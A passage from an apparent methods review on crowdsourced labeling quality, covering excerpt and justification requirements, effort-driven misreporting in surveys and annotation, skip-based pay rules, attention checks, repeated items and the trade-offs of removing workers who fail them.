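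3. It keeps every judgment whose excerpt reaches the cut-off with at least one other excerpt, and discards the rest.

The experiment isolates only the filter's effect among the three, because the same workers supplied the labels with and without the filter. Accuracy rose from 92% to 96% with the filter, or 28 fewer mislabeled pages out of 700.

The filter lowered accuracy in a follow-up study. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) collected excerpts with 24,955 judgments on 4,991 pages. Filtering reduced the accuracy of majority voting from 79.9% to 77.9%, about 100 more pages labeled wrong, and the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method from 79.8% to 74.9%. The follow-up used different searches, archived pages instead of live ones, and a different way of choosing pages, and any of these changes could explain the different result.

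The filter's design may also be to blame. Two careless workers who both copy a page's opening lines will match perfectly, while a careful worker who finds the relevant passage further down may match nobody. The fixed sentence for unhelpful text makes this worse. If two of the five workers type it, their similarity and the cut-off are both 1, so the filter discards the other three unless two of them copied exactly the same text. In the follow-up, Kutlu and colleagues found that some workers spammed by typing this sentence for pages that contained only text.

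Checking whether the excerpt appears on the page is simpler and probably safer. In the follow-up, 11.5% of judgments had an excerpt from a different page. Kutlu and colleagues also read 1,000 judgments of pages on which the crowd and NIST disagreed, and 78% of the spam they found had such an excerpt. The check doesn't depend on what other workers copied, so it wouldn't penalise someone for an unusual opinion. It could flag a few honest workers, since some links redirected and a worker may have copied from the page that opened.

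The follow-up also shows that asking for an excerpt doesn't keep spammers away. Everybody had to supply one, yet Kutlu and colleagues classed 184 of the 500 judgments on one topic, folk remedies for a sore throat, as spam.

Excerpts can reveal mistakes that the labels alone don't show. In the hand-checked sample, about 27% of the crowd judgments that matched the researchers' own verdict seemed to be right by accident. Conversely, one worker who was asked to find quotations from Sun Tzu copied out a perfect example but marked the page "definitely not relevant". It would be better to correct that label than to delete it.

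In the third version of the original experiment, a second worker saw the first worker's label and excerpt and could confirm or change the label. These reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong labels and changed none of the right ones to wrong ones. The two-person process reached 85% accuracy, about the same as five people giving labels alone. On a question of opinion, though, seeing someone else's answer and argument could easily sway people.

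### Reasons in the worker's own words

CrowdTruth's effort-consistency check asks for a typed reason, so the results for copied excerpts may not apply to it. Kutlu and colleagues summarise several earlier studies of free-text reasons, with less encouraging results. Alonso (2009) found that requiring written feedback produced a lot of unhelpful text and recommended making it optional. Chang and colleagues (2017) reported that asking for reasons did not by itself make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify their answers, then reconsider them after reading an opposing argument. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on extra labels worked better.

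One possible explanation is that asking for an excerpt works mainly by making people read. A worker has to open a page and look through it to copy evidence from it, but can type "not relevant to the topic" in a free-text box without reading the page. Testing this would require giving both kinds of request to similar workers on the same items.

Fact-checking studies offer some indirect evidence. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes workers who rated the truthfulness of statements about COVID-19. They used a search engine to find a web page as evidence and then wrote a justification. Workers whose justification included text copied from that page made slightly smaller errors than the others. But everyone had to give a justification, and the result is only a correlation. The better workers may have been the ones who read the page, so telling the others to copy from it wouldn't necessarily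 improve their ratings.

Copied text can also be a sign of cheating. Eickhoff and de Vries list pasting text from the web among the common ways to cheat on open questions, and say that it is very hard to detect with software when each answer is different. In Soprano's study, the worker had named the source, so the copied text could be compared with it.

Soprano also repeated the task over four rounds, a month apart, with new workers each time. He examined the 24 statements that workers most often misjudged and counted the responses with both an irrelevant web page and a justification that explained nothing. These made up 15% of responses in the first round, 20% in the second, 51% in the third and 75% in the fourth. Every round required a justification, so the requirement evidently didn't drive careless workers away or make them think. Removing the bad responses barely changed the combined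 ratings, which suggests that checking responses did little good either, although he removed them only for the statements he had examined.

A good justification does not guarantee that the label agrees with it. Some workers found a fact-checking article, wrote that the statement was false, and still rated it true. Others found the correct verdict but changed it to suit their own opinion.

### Questions of taste

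All of these experiments judged workers against an outside standard, such as Wikipedia administrators' ratings or TREC's relevance labels. None had workers say which of two chatbot answers they preferred. Kutlu and colleagues leave tasks with several valid answers to future work, though they expect excerpts to help distinguish real opinions from random clicking.

Requiring written justifications should also deter careless workers when the question is one of taste, since they have the same reason to avoid extra writing. But honest people who type slowly or are working in a second language may also decide that the job isn't worth five cents. If their preferences differ from everyone else's, their absence will shift the results, and this will be hard to notice because there is no accuracy score for questions of taste.

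The effect of more careful thinking is harder to predict. On a relevance task, reading more of the page brings a worker closer to the right answer. In a preference comparison, however, having to give a reason could change what the worker values, because a factual error or an extra piece of information is much easier to quote than a friendly tone. Workers might start choosing the answer that is easier to defend, and the reward model would then learn to score such answers higher.

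Higher agreement alone wouldn't show that written justifications improve labels. In McDonnell and colleagues' experiment, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.61 to 0.79 when workers had to copy excerpts. Accuracy rose too, so the change was an improvement. On a question of taste, the same increase could mean that workers guessed less, or that those with minority views stopped expressing them.

A project could still test whether a quotation comes from one of the two answers. Comparing workers' excerpts with each other makes less sense, because two people can like the same answer for different reasons. Reading the reasons might also help the project tell an honest dissenter from a spammer, which it can't do from labels alone. The worker who marked the strict diet plan as harmful could explain why, while a spammer would have to make up a reason. Making one up used to take some effort, but a chatbot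 can now do it in seconds.

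## Experiments on whether extra work changes the answer chosen

Kittur et al. and Kutlu et al. asked workers for extra work regardless of their answer. CrowdTruth's effort-consistency check mostly adds work to the quick answer, so it also changes how much effort each answer takes relative to the others.

### A simple cost model

In the simplest model, a careless worker always picks the quickest answer, so if he has to fill in a text box for that answer, he switches to the next quickest. How much this distorts the labels depends on how often each answer is correct.

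In an invented version of the medical task, workers choose "none", "treats" or one of three other relations. "None" is right for 30% of sentences and "treats" for 20%. Eighty percent of the workers are careful and always right, and the other 20% always take the quickest option.

| | True share | "None" is quickest | Text box on "none", so "treats" is quickest | All answers take equally long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
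| "None" | 30% | 44% | 24% | 28% |
| "Treats" | 20% | 16% | 36% | 20% |
| Other three relations | 50% | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| Wrong labels | – | 14% | 16% | 16% |

When "none" is quickest, careful workers contribute 24 percentage points to its share (80% of 30%) and careless workers add 20. With the text box, only the careful workers' 24 points remain. The last column assumes that careless workers choose each of the five answers equally often when they have nothing to gain from any particular one.

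The check brings "none" closer to its true share, from 14 points too high to 6 points too low. If n is the true share of "none" and s is the share of careless workers, the error is s × (1 − n) without the check and s × n with it. The check thus improves the figure for "none" if fewer than half of the items truly belong there, and worsens it if more than half do. However, "treats" is now 16 points too high and slightly more labels are wrong than before, which a project that looked only at "none" would miss.

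A careless worker has a reason to choose whichever answer is quickest, and only making every answer take equal work removes that reason. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same principle that if all answers take the same work, none should have an advantage. Equal work doesn't make anyone read, so 16% of the labels in the last column are still wrong, but the errors are no longer concentrated on one answer.

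It is also hard to make every answer take the same amount of time, because the relevant time is how long each answer takes to fake. Someone who pastes the same sentence into every text box may spend 20 seconds on the first item and two seconds on the tenth.

The example leaves out two other possible effects of the check. It may drive careless workers away, as the CrowdTruth team hoped. If half of them left, the share of "none" answers would rise from 24% to 27%, and if all of them left, it would reach the true 30%. The check may also discourage careful workers from choosing "none". If they replaced one in ten of their "none" answers with something else to avoid the typing, the share would fall from 24% to 22%.

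### Survey respondents who learn to say no

Survey researchers have studied for years whether careful people change their answers to avoid extra work. Many surveys contain filter questions, such as whether someone has a second job, where "yes" leads to follow-up questions and "no" skips them. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each filter, so people can learn that "yes" means more work. In the grouped format, people answer all the filters before seeing any follow-ups. If people say "yes" less often in the interleafed format, they may be giving false answers to shorten the survey, which researchers call motivated misreporting.

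The early experiments asked about mental health, where people might say "no" out of embarrassment. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed versus Grouped Format*, therefore used mostly non-sensitive topics. The format still affected answers, and its effect grew as people answered more filters and was larger when the follow-up questions were harder. Both patterns are expected if people say "no" to avoid work, since they need a few filters to learn that "yes" leads to more questions, and harder follow-ups take more effort. But when the researchers checked some of the answers against other data, they found no evidence that the grouped format made the filter answers more accurate.

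That left open the possibility that the grouped format collects too many yeses, because people who answer a string of yes/no questions can slip into agreeing with everything. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, tested this with a telephone survey linked to administrative records. They found strong evidence of motivated misreporting and weaker evidence of automatic agreement. This time the grouped format did produce more accurate answers, although the misreporting doesn't always happen.

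Eckman and Kreuter (2018) measured a closely related effect in *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*. They sampled people from German employment records, and 1,102 completed the relevant part of a web survey. Respondents reported the employers they had worked for and the places they had lived, and answered four follow-up questions about each. A random half said how many employers or places they had to report before seeing any follow-ups. The other half described one employer or place, answered the follow-ups, and then said whether there was another.

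People who could see the follow-ups coming reported about one fewer employer or place per topic, when the overall average was three. In that group 29 people said that they had never had an employer, compared with two in the other group, though everyone in the sample had held a job. (Part of that gap comes from an extra filter question, "Have you ever been employed?", which only the first of these groups saw.)

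Eckman and Kreuter compared the number of employers reported by 679 people, who had given permission, with official records. People who gave a total first were right more often. Undercounting was common in both groups but much more common among those who could anticipate the follow-up questions. The records leave out some jobs, such as those of civil servants, but this should affect both groups equally.

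When the follow-ups were hidden, people gave an honest count but skipped more of the details. By the fifth employer or place, people who had committed to a total left an average of 1.9 of the four follow-up questions unanswered, compared with fewer than 0.3 in the other group. An annotation project might see the same effect if it collected all the labels in a batch before asking for any reasons. It would probably get a more honest share of "none" labels but worse explanations, at least until workers learned to expect requests for reasons in later batches.

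At the end of the survey, Eckman and Kreuter asked respondents who had given a total whether they had forgotten anything, and 95 people added more employers or places even though they knew each would bring more questions. An earlier telephone survey about sexual violence had mixed results. Men reported more events when they gave a total first than when the follow-ups came after each event (4.6 against 3.5), but women reported fewer (5.9 against 6.3). *Motivated Misreporting in Smartphone Surveys* (2022) still found the basic filter effect, with fewer yeses in the interleafed format on both computers and phones.

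Most of these survey respondents answered most questions properly, so they weren't spammers, but they trimmed their answers when a truthful answer would have taken longer. If crowd workers do the same, adding a text box to the "none" option will change the answers of honest workers as well as careless ones. The comparison is limited because surveys mostly ask people to recall their own lives, while a crowd worker has the item on the screen.

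### Screen layouts that change the labels

Annotation researchers have run similar experiments on task layout. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 workers label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts and collected three judgments per tweet under each layout.

Kern and colleagues report the shares of offensive and hateful labels but not the share labelled as neither. That share depends on how many tweets got both labels, so the last column gives its possible range, from no overlap between the two labels to complete overlap.

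| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech | Possible share of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 21.6–48.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 11.6–41.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 13.3–41.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 12.1–45.6% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 9.2–41.0% |

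Workers who saw everything on one screen used each of the two labels least often. It is unclear whether they overused "neither" because it was quick, since the possible rates of "neither" overlap too much between layouts. If the share of items given both labels was the same in the first two layouts, "neither" was ten points more common on one screen. If that share was ten points lower on one screen, "neither" was equally common in both layouts.

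Counting clicks doesn't settle this either. On one screen, choosing "neither", "offensive" alone or "hate speech" alone takes one click, and choosing both "offensive" and "hate speech" takes two. On separate screens, every tweet requires two answers. Annotators saving clicks on one screen could therefore be choosing one label where two applied, which is one of the explanations Kern and colleagues suggest. They published the individual labels, so anyone could check this by counting the tweets marked "neither".

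Fatigue may also matter. Workers who labelled all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language, or in the reverse order, applied each label less often on the second pass. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%.

An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, published in 2022, makes it harder to explain these results by effort. Workers marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, but only 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order, when the questions were on separate screens. Splitting the questions lowered the offensive share in this experiment but raised it in the 2023 one. Layout can evidently change a label's share by several percentage points, but nobody can yet predict the direction.

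The shifts also carry over into models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a language model on each layout's labels and tested all five models on labels pooled from every layout. On offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. But four fifths of the test labels came from the other layouts, so the test partly measured how closely each model's training labels resembled those from other layouts. On hate speech, the one-screen model ranked in the middle.

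*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment on AI systems. Seven language models labeled Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, producing about 756,000 labels each for hate speech and offensive language. Some designs asked for a confidence score with every label, which adds the same work to all answers. Unlike a human annotator, a language model doesn't gain free time by answering "neither", so experiments like this could help separate the effects of wording from those of saving effort.

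### A text box on one answer

Beck and colleagues' 2025 experiment comes closest to testing the effort-consistency check. Its 2,784 workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect. A random half also had to type the right value whenever they chose "incorrect", while "correct" always took one click.

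Without the typing, the two answers took about the same effort to enter, but the text box made one of them more work. The researchers assigned workers at random, so the results don't depend on which workers preferred which job, though people could still quit partway. Experts had established the right values beforehand, so Beck and colleagues could measure both how often workers chose "incorrect" and how often they were right.

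Workers who had to type a value chose "incorrect" less often. They missed more of the AI's errors but wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers. In a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they spent, they still chose "incorrect" less often, but accuracy was about the same in both groups.

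The scores come from the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one. For accuracy to rise by two points on that mix, the false alarm rate must have fallen considerably more than the rate of missed errors rose. If the share of errors that workers missed rose by three percentage points, for example, their false alarm rate must have fallen by almost nine points.

The text box could have reduced false alarms by making workers recheck, since a worker who suspects a figure but can't find a better one may realise that the AI was right. But rechecking shouldn't make people miss more errors. A general shift towards answering "correct", which takes less work, would explain both the fewer false alarms and the additional missed errors, and it can raise accuracy without workers reading the tables any better. On one table, the suggested figure was right but only 21% of workers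 accepted it, because recognising it as right required knowing a technical rule about how companies report emissions. Anything that pushes workers towards "correct" would improve accuracy on a table like that.

The box moved answers in the direction the cost model predicts, but accuracy didn't fall on this set of tables. The same shift would have lowered accuracy if enough of the AI's suggestions had been wrong. If workers miss 3 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions and raise false alarms on 9 points fewer of the correct ones, the box raises accuracy as long as fewer than three quarters of the suggestions are wrong.

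Most of these workers also seem to have been trying. Beck and colleagues saw little sign of people rushing or giving the same answer every time, and some workers wrote in to say how motivated they were. Adding a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth to the standard £1.95 payment made no meaningful difference to any of the measures. This supports the survey evidence that ordinary, fairly conscientious people are influenced by how much work an answer takes.

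Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work if this effect is unwelcome. One group of workers judges whether each figure is correct and another supplies the missing values, so both answers take the first group the same effort. A project could similarly have other workers write the reasons for "none" answers, but it could then no longer use those reasons to check whether the original worker had read the item.

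No published study appears to have randomly assigned whether workers were asked to justify answering that no category applies, and measured both how often they chose that answer and how often they were right. Beck and colleagues' workers were rejecting a suggestion, which is a different judgment from saying that nothing on a list applies. They also typed a number that they could look up in the table, which may be easier or harder than inventing a reason.

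The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A project would take items with known labels, about 30% of them truly "none", and randomly assign workers to give no reasons, reasons only for "none", or reasons for every answer. It would then compare how often each group chose each answer, how accurate the groups were and how many workers quit. Tracking only "none" would not be enough, because in the invented example "treats" was the most distorted answer after the check.

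### Paying people to skip

Some workers may choose "none" because they don't know the answer. With a skip option, they can leave the question unanswered instead, and the project can treat it as missing data. But if skipped questions pay the same as answered ones, the quickest way to earn the money is to skip every question.

Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed a pay rule in 2015 that rewards people for skipping only when they are unsure. Geng, Li and Varshney (2019), in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*, set it out as a fixed payment plus a bonus that depends on G known-answer questions hidden among the rest:

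bonus = maximum bonus × T^G × (one factor for each known-answer question)

Each known-answer question multiplies the bonus by 1/T for a right answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer, where T is the confidence level above which workers should answer. With a maximum bonus of $1, three known-answer questions and T = 0.75, a worker earns $1 for three right answers, 75 cents for two right answers and a skip, and 42 cents for three skips. A single wrong answer reduces the bonus to zero.

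If a worker is right with probability t, answering a question multiplies their expected bonus by t/T, while skipping it leaves the bonus unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected bonus only if t is greater than T. Geng and colleagues report that this is the only rule that rewards honest skipping in this way and pays the minimum to anyone who gets every known-answer question they attempt wrong.

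A spammer who guesses on a yes/no question has an even chance of being right (t = 0.5). If he guesses on all three known-answer questions, he has a one-in-eight chance of the full dollar, worth 12.5 cents on average. If he skips everything, he gets 42 cents without reading the questions. Each guess cuts his expected bonus by a third, so he earns the most by skipping every question. The project then pays him and gets no labels, but it also avoids false ones. If the only way to skip is to click "none", skipping can produce false labels too, because each skip counts as a claim about the item.

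People don't calculate expected values this exactly, so Geng and colleagues apply prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people misjudge risk. In this theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and treat small probabilities as larger than they are. With typical values from Tversky's experiments, an honest worker facing T = 0.75 would skip unless she was more than 90% sure. The rule would then collect fewer labels than the project intended, and if workers are less sure about one category than about the others, that category would lose the most labels.

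Geng and colleagues conclude that a spammer who wants the most money should still either answer everything or skip everything, but which of the two depends on how the crowd behaves. Li and Varshney (2017), in *Optimal Crowdsourced Classification with a Reject Option in the Presence of Spammers*, had already worked out how to combine the answers if spammers do one or the other. Their method doesn't try to identify individual spammers. It weights each worker by the number of questions answered:

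weight = 1 / [H × μ^n + (A / (2^N × (1 − m)^N) if n = N)]

Here H is the number of honest workers, μ is their average accuracy when they answer, and m is how often they skip. A is the number of spammers who answer everything, N is the number of questions, and n is how many of them this worker answered. The project estimates these quantities from the data, using known-answer questions to help.

If there are no spammers, people who answer more questions get more weight, since answering is a sign of confidence. With μ = 0.75 and three questions, someone who answers all three gets 1.78 times the weight of someone who answers one, and someone who answers two gets 1.33 times. If 14 of 50 workers are spammers, half of whom answer everything, and honest workers skip half the questions, the weight for answering all three falls from 1.78 to 1.22. This is less than the weight for answering two, because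 a complete set of answers is now slight evidence that a worker is a spammer.

In simulations with this mixture, Li and Varshney's rule classified objects more accurately than both the version that ignores spammers and a simple majority vote without a skip option. With enough spammers, the version that ignores them did worse than the majority vote, because it gave the most weight to people who guessed on everything.

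All of these workers were simulated, and the spammers behaved exactly as the theory assumed. Honest workers who know the subject well and answer every question have their answers given less weight, as spammers do. A spammer who skipped one question at random would get the highest weight of all, though the pay rule gives him no reason to try this.

### Removing people who say "impossible" too often

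Another way to discourage quick answers is to remove the workers who give them most often. Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, used Mechanical Turk to collect UNcommonsense, a dataset of explanations for unlikely events. Workers read a short situation and a surprising outcome, then wrote one to three sentences to connect them. In one example, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and dislikes it, but then wants to stay and eat more. One possible explanation is that he doesn't want to disappoint his partner.

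If no explanation was possible, workers could say so and give a reason. Both choices involved typing, but explaining why Cameron wants more sushi takes some imagination, while "this makes no sense" fits any item. Zhao and colleagues dropped items that more than half of the workers had marked as impossible. They also removed workers who used the mark "too often", but they don't say how often that was or how many people they removed.

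The rule makes sense for removing workers who mark everything as impossible, but it can also remove honest workers with a strict standard. In the earlier example of 100 workers, "none" is right 30% of the time and 20 workers are spammers. Suppose the 80 honest workers disagree about borderline cases, so that 40 of them answer "none" on 20% of items and the other 40 do so on 40%, which still averages 30%. The table shows the share of "none" answers after each removal rule.

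| Who the project removes | Spammers always choose "none" | Spammers never choose "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44% | 24% |
| Anyone who chooses "none" over 90% of the time | 30% | 24% |
| Anyone who chooses "none" over 35% of the time | 20% | 13% |

A cut-off of 90% works perfectly on spammers who always choose "none". A cut-off of 35% removes the same spammers but also all 40 strict workers, which makes the result ten points too low. The rule never removes anyone for choosing "none" too rarely, so its mistakes all lower the share of "none" answers.

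In the right-hand column, the spammers have already switched to another answer because of a text box. The removal rule can't catch any of them, and the strict cut-off removes only honest people. With both defences, the project gets a share of 13% when the true share is 30%, which is further off than the 44% it would have got with no defences.

In small batches, workers can also break the rule by chance. A worker who says "none" to 30% of items in the long run will go over 35% in about 23% of batches of 20. Workers who hear about the rule also have a new reason to avoid "none", since they might lose the job for using it.

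The damage to UNcommonsense was probably limited. Zhao and colleagues wanted good explanations, not an estimate of how many outcomes are impossible. They had also screened 520 people and accepted only the 204 who wrote well enough, so there may have been few spammers left to catch. The most likely harm is that some impossible items stayed in the dataset because the people who would have voted against them had been removed. Since annotators gave a reason for every "impossible" answer, researchers on a project like this can read the reasons from those who chose it most often before deciding whom to remove.

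## Attention checks, known-answer questions and repeated items

A worker whose labels differ from everyone else's may be guessing or may hold an unusual view, and a project can't tell which from the labels alone. It can get more evidence by placing small tests among the items. Several of these tests come from survey research, where some paid respondents also click through without reading.

- Instructed responses tell people which answer to give. A questionnaire described in *Data from the Multi-Sensitivity Study* (2026) included the line "Please select 6 on this question".
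- Trick instructions put the required answer where a careless reader will miss it. In *The role of socio-economic and lifestyle factors in hearing function* (2026), participants read that they must choose Thailand when asked for their favourite country. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025), one question began like its neighbours, with an expert's view of a government policy, and then told people to answer 73.
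- Hidden known-answer questions look like any other item, but the project already has the correct label. The soup recipe that nobody found harmful could serve as one.
- Visible known-answer questions work the same way, except that workers see the correct answer as soon as they have submitted their own.
- Time thresholds reject work that someone finished implausibly fast. The Multi-Sensitivity team treated anything under nine minutes as impossible.
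- Repeated items appear twice, and the project compares the two answers.

Each test catches different people:

| Test | Random spammer | Fixed spammer | Careful dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed response or trick instruction | Usually fails | Fails, unless the required answer is the usual one | Passes |
| Known-answer questions | Usually fails | Fails if the correct answers vary | Passes if the questions are factual |
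| Time threshold | Fails if fast | Fails if fast | Passes |
| Repeated items | Often fails | Passes | Usually passes |

The dissenter in the five-worker example came last or joint last on nearly every label-based score. She would pass an instructed-response check and would probably label the diet plan the same way twice. The spammer who always clicked "no" would fail a check that asked for "yes". These tests can therefore separate two workers whom the label-based filters confused. However, a worker who reads the check may still skim everything else.

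### How strict to be

Careful people sometimes fail checks too. Suppose they slip on 3% of them, while a guesser picks one of five options at random:

| Rule | Careful people removed | Guessers kept |
|---|---|---|
| One check, remove anyone who fails it | 3% | 20% |
| Three checks, remove anyone who fails one | 9% | 1% |
| Three checks, remove anyone who fails two | 0.3% | 10% |

Three checks with one permitted failure do better than a single check on both counts. The platform Prolific similarly lets researchers reject a participant's data after two failed checks. The Bias-and-Expertise study was much stricter and kept only people who passed four attention checks and two memory questions. At the same 3% slip rate, six compulsory tests would remove about 17% of careful people.

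Time thresholds involve a similar choice. *Knowledge, attitude, and correlates of HIV post-exposure prophylaxis among medical students* (2026) set a minimum of 180 seconds for a questionnaire that the median participant in the final sample finished in 9.1 minutes. A limit that low catches only extreme haste, but a limit of eight minutes would have removed many people who simply read fast. Unusual response times also don't imply that bots are answering, according to *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), a reply to researchers who had raised the alarm about bots.

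### Known answers, hidden and visible

One rule of thumb, worked out for estimation tasks such as guessing prices, sets the number of known-answer questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker gives. A worker who labels 100 items would get ten. If the questions are yes/no and the pass mark is eight, a worker who guesses at random has a 5% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance.

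A worker who always clicks "no" passes if eight of the ten correct answers are "no". This could easily happen if the project picks the questions at random from mostly harmless replies. If five correct answers are "yes" and five are "no", the same worker scores five and fails. The project also needs a large enough pool of questions, because workers who keep seeing the same ones learn to recognise them.

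A visible question is no longer secret once a worker has seen the feedback, but it may have taught the worker something. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, a study done largely at Amazon, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) compared visible questions with several other standard ways of improving quality. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around every face in 140 photographs, each with one to 14 faces. The workers came from a pool already qualified for this kind of job, and the team removed only three people as obvious spammers, so the experiment is mostly about ordinary carelessness.

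The score for a face is the area that the worker's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A missed face scores zero, and a perfect set of boxes averages 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 16 cents for up to seven faces, 44 cents for more | 73.7 |
| Pay set in advance at four cents per face | 69.1 |
| Four cents per image, plus a bonus for each further face marked correctly | 59.5 |
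| Some workers point out the faces, others draw the boxes | 71.7 |
| The answer key points out the faces, workers draw the boxes | 67.5 |
| Workers take turns adding boxes to the same image | 55.6 |
| Visible known-answer questions, one image in five | 75.5 |

Only the visible questions beat the baseline. Splitting the job between two groups of workers made no clear difference, and the other four methods made the boxes worse. Hettiachchi and colleagues think bonuses did poorly mainly because the advertised price was low and workers had to trust someone they didn't know to pay the rest.

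The gain of 1.8 points is small and less certain than the published significance test implies. That test treats each submission as independent, but only 24 workers supplied all the baseline data, and different workers did each version of the job.

A later version reached 79.3. It showed workers a running accuracy score, paid bonuses to the better ones, and blocked people who failed three known-answer questions in a row with a low average. Most of the improvement came on the images with the most faces, where workers had the strongest reason to stop early. The questions therefore seem to have discouraged this shortcut without making it take more work.

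However, blocking poor workers would raise the average even if nobody drew better boxes, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the feedback. Many workers also left after a few images when they encountered visible questions, and Hettiachchi and colleagues count these departures as a benefit. As with written justifications, the labels may have improved partly because different workers produced them.

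Quality slipped over time when all the questions came at the start, but held steady when they came at regular intervals. A schedule with frequent questions early on and rare ones later did equally well, and used 11 of a worker's first 100 images instead of 20. Warning workers that they would lose future jobs if their work was poor worked about as well as offering them a bonus.

Faces have correct positions, so feedback about them only trains workers. On a question of opinion, the same feedback would tell workers which opinion the project expects. The choice of examples matters even on tasks with right answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which training examples biased workers and an even spread of correct labels among the visible questions gave the best results. If "none" is never the right answer to a visible question, workers may conclude that they should avoid it.

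### The same item twice

Repeated items measure how predictable a worker is. If a spammer ignores the item and gives answer k a share ξ(k) of the time, then

P(same answer twice) = Σ ξ(k)²

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Someone who picks evenly between two answers repeats himself 50% of the time, and someone who picks evenly among five does so 20% of the time. Someone who clicks "no" on 90% of items scores 82%, and a fixed spammer scores 100%. An honest worker who changes her mind about one item in 20 scores 95%, so the fixed spammer looks more reliable than she does.

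Williams, Goh and colleagues (2017), in *Deja Vu*, tested repetition on 402 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker counted either flowers in pictures of dried plants or the Greek letter tau in pictures of ancient papyri. One of the ten pictures appeared twice, with one or six others in between, and half the workers saw it mirrored the second time.

Fourteen workers reported a count of 1 for every picture. The form didn't accept zero, so 1 was the quickest answer. Williams and colleagues removed them as apparent spammers before the analysis. The repeated picture would not have caught them, because giving the same answer both times would have resulted in perfect scores.

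Among the workers who remained, those who gave similar counts both times were more accurate at counting flowers, but no more accurate at counting taus. One likely reason is that a worker who mistakes another letter for a tau will make the same mistake twice. Workers who agreed more closely with the median worker were more accurate on both tasks.

Williams and colleagues' table lists only 26 exact matches for flowers and 40 for taus, or about one worker in six, although they describe most workers as perfectly consistent. Some pictures contained dozens of objects, so honest people could easily be off by a few. Requiring identical counts would have kept all 14 spammers and rejected about five in six of the other workers.

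The test was hard to notice, as between 90% and 95% of participants said they hadn't recognised the repeated picture. Mirroring the picture didn't affect consistency for flowers but lowered it for taus, presumably because a reversed letter is harder to read.

Changing a repeated item slightly the second time it appears can catch some spammers who always give the same answer. Swapping the sides does this in preference comparisons. Asking "Is this reply harmless?" after "Is this reply harmful?" would expose someone who always clicks "no", but it would also wrongly flag a few honest people who don't notice the change. An instructed response catches the same spammers with less confusion, so repeated items and attention checks work better together than either alone.

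### Who fails, and what happens when they are gone

Some groups fail attention checks more often than others. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* that passing trick instructions was related to age, education and race. Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2019) found in *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* that young and less educated people failed instructed-response items more often. A project that removes everyone who fails will therefore tend to keep an older and better-educated group than it recruited.

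Keeping inattentive respondents causes problems too. Alvarez and colleagues found that ignoring inattention biased estimates of political attitudes, because inattentive people answered the other questions differently. Inattention also shrinks the effects measured in experiments. If a fifth of participants answer without reading, a true effect of ten percentage points will show up as about eight.

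Whether removing workers who fail a check does more good than harm depends on what those workers were doing. Suppose a project hires 100 younger and 100 older workers to judge one reply, and 20 of the younger and five of the older fail a check. Among those who pass, 40% of the younger and 20% of the older workers call the reply harmful. The table shows the share of "harmful" answers under three policies. Reweighting counts each remaining younger worker as 1.25 people and each remaining older worker as about 1.05, which restores the original balance of ages.

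| The 25 workers who failed | True share | Keep everyone | Remove them | Remove and reweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share their age group's views but clicked "not harmful" unread | 30% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 30% |
| Share their age group's views and answered honestly | 30% | 30% | 29.1% | 30% |
| Answered honestly, and 60% of them find the reply harmful | 33% | 33% | 29.1% | 30% |

Removing workers who fail the checks brings the result much closer to the truth if those workers were careless, and reweighting corrects the remaining error. If they were honest people with different views, removing them makes the result less accurate, and reweighting by age barely helps because the people who hold those views are no longer in the data. A project can easily reweight by age and education if it has collected them, but not by a worker's impatience with trick questions.

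In experiments, it is also risky to drop people who fail a check that comes after the treatment, the part of an experiment that differs between groups. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if the treatment influences who fails, the people left in each group are no longer comparable. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations whose researchers had dropped people for failing such a check.

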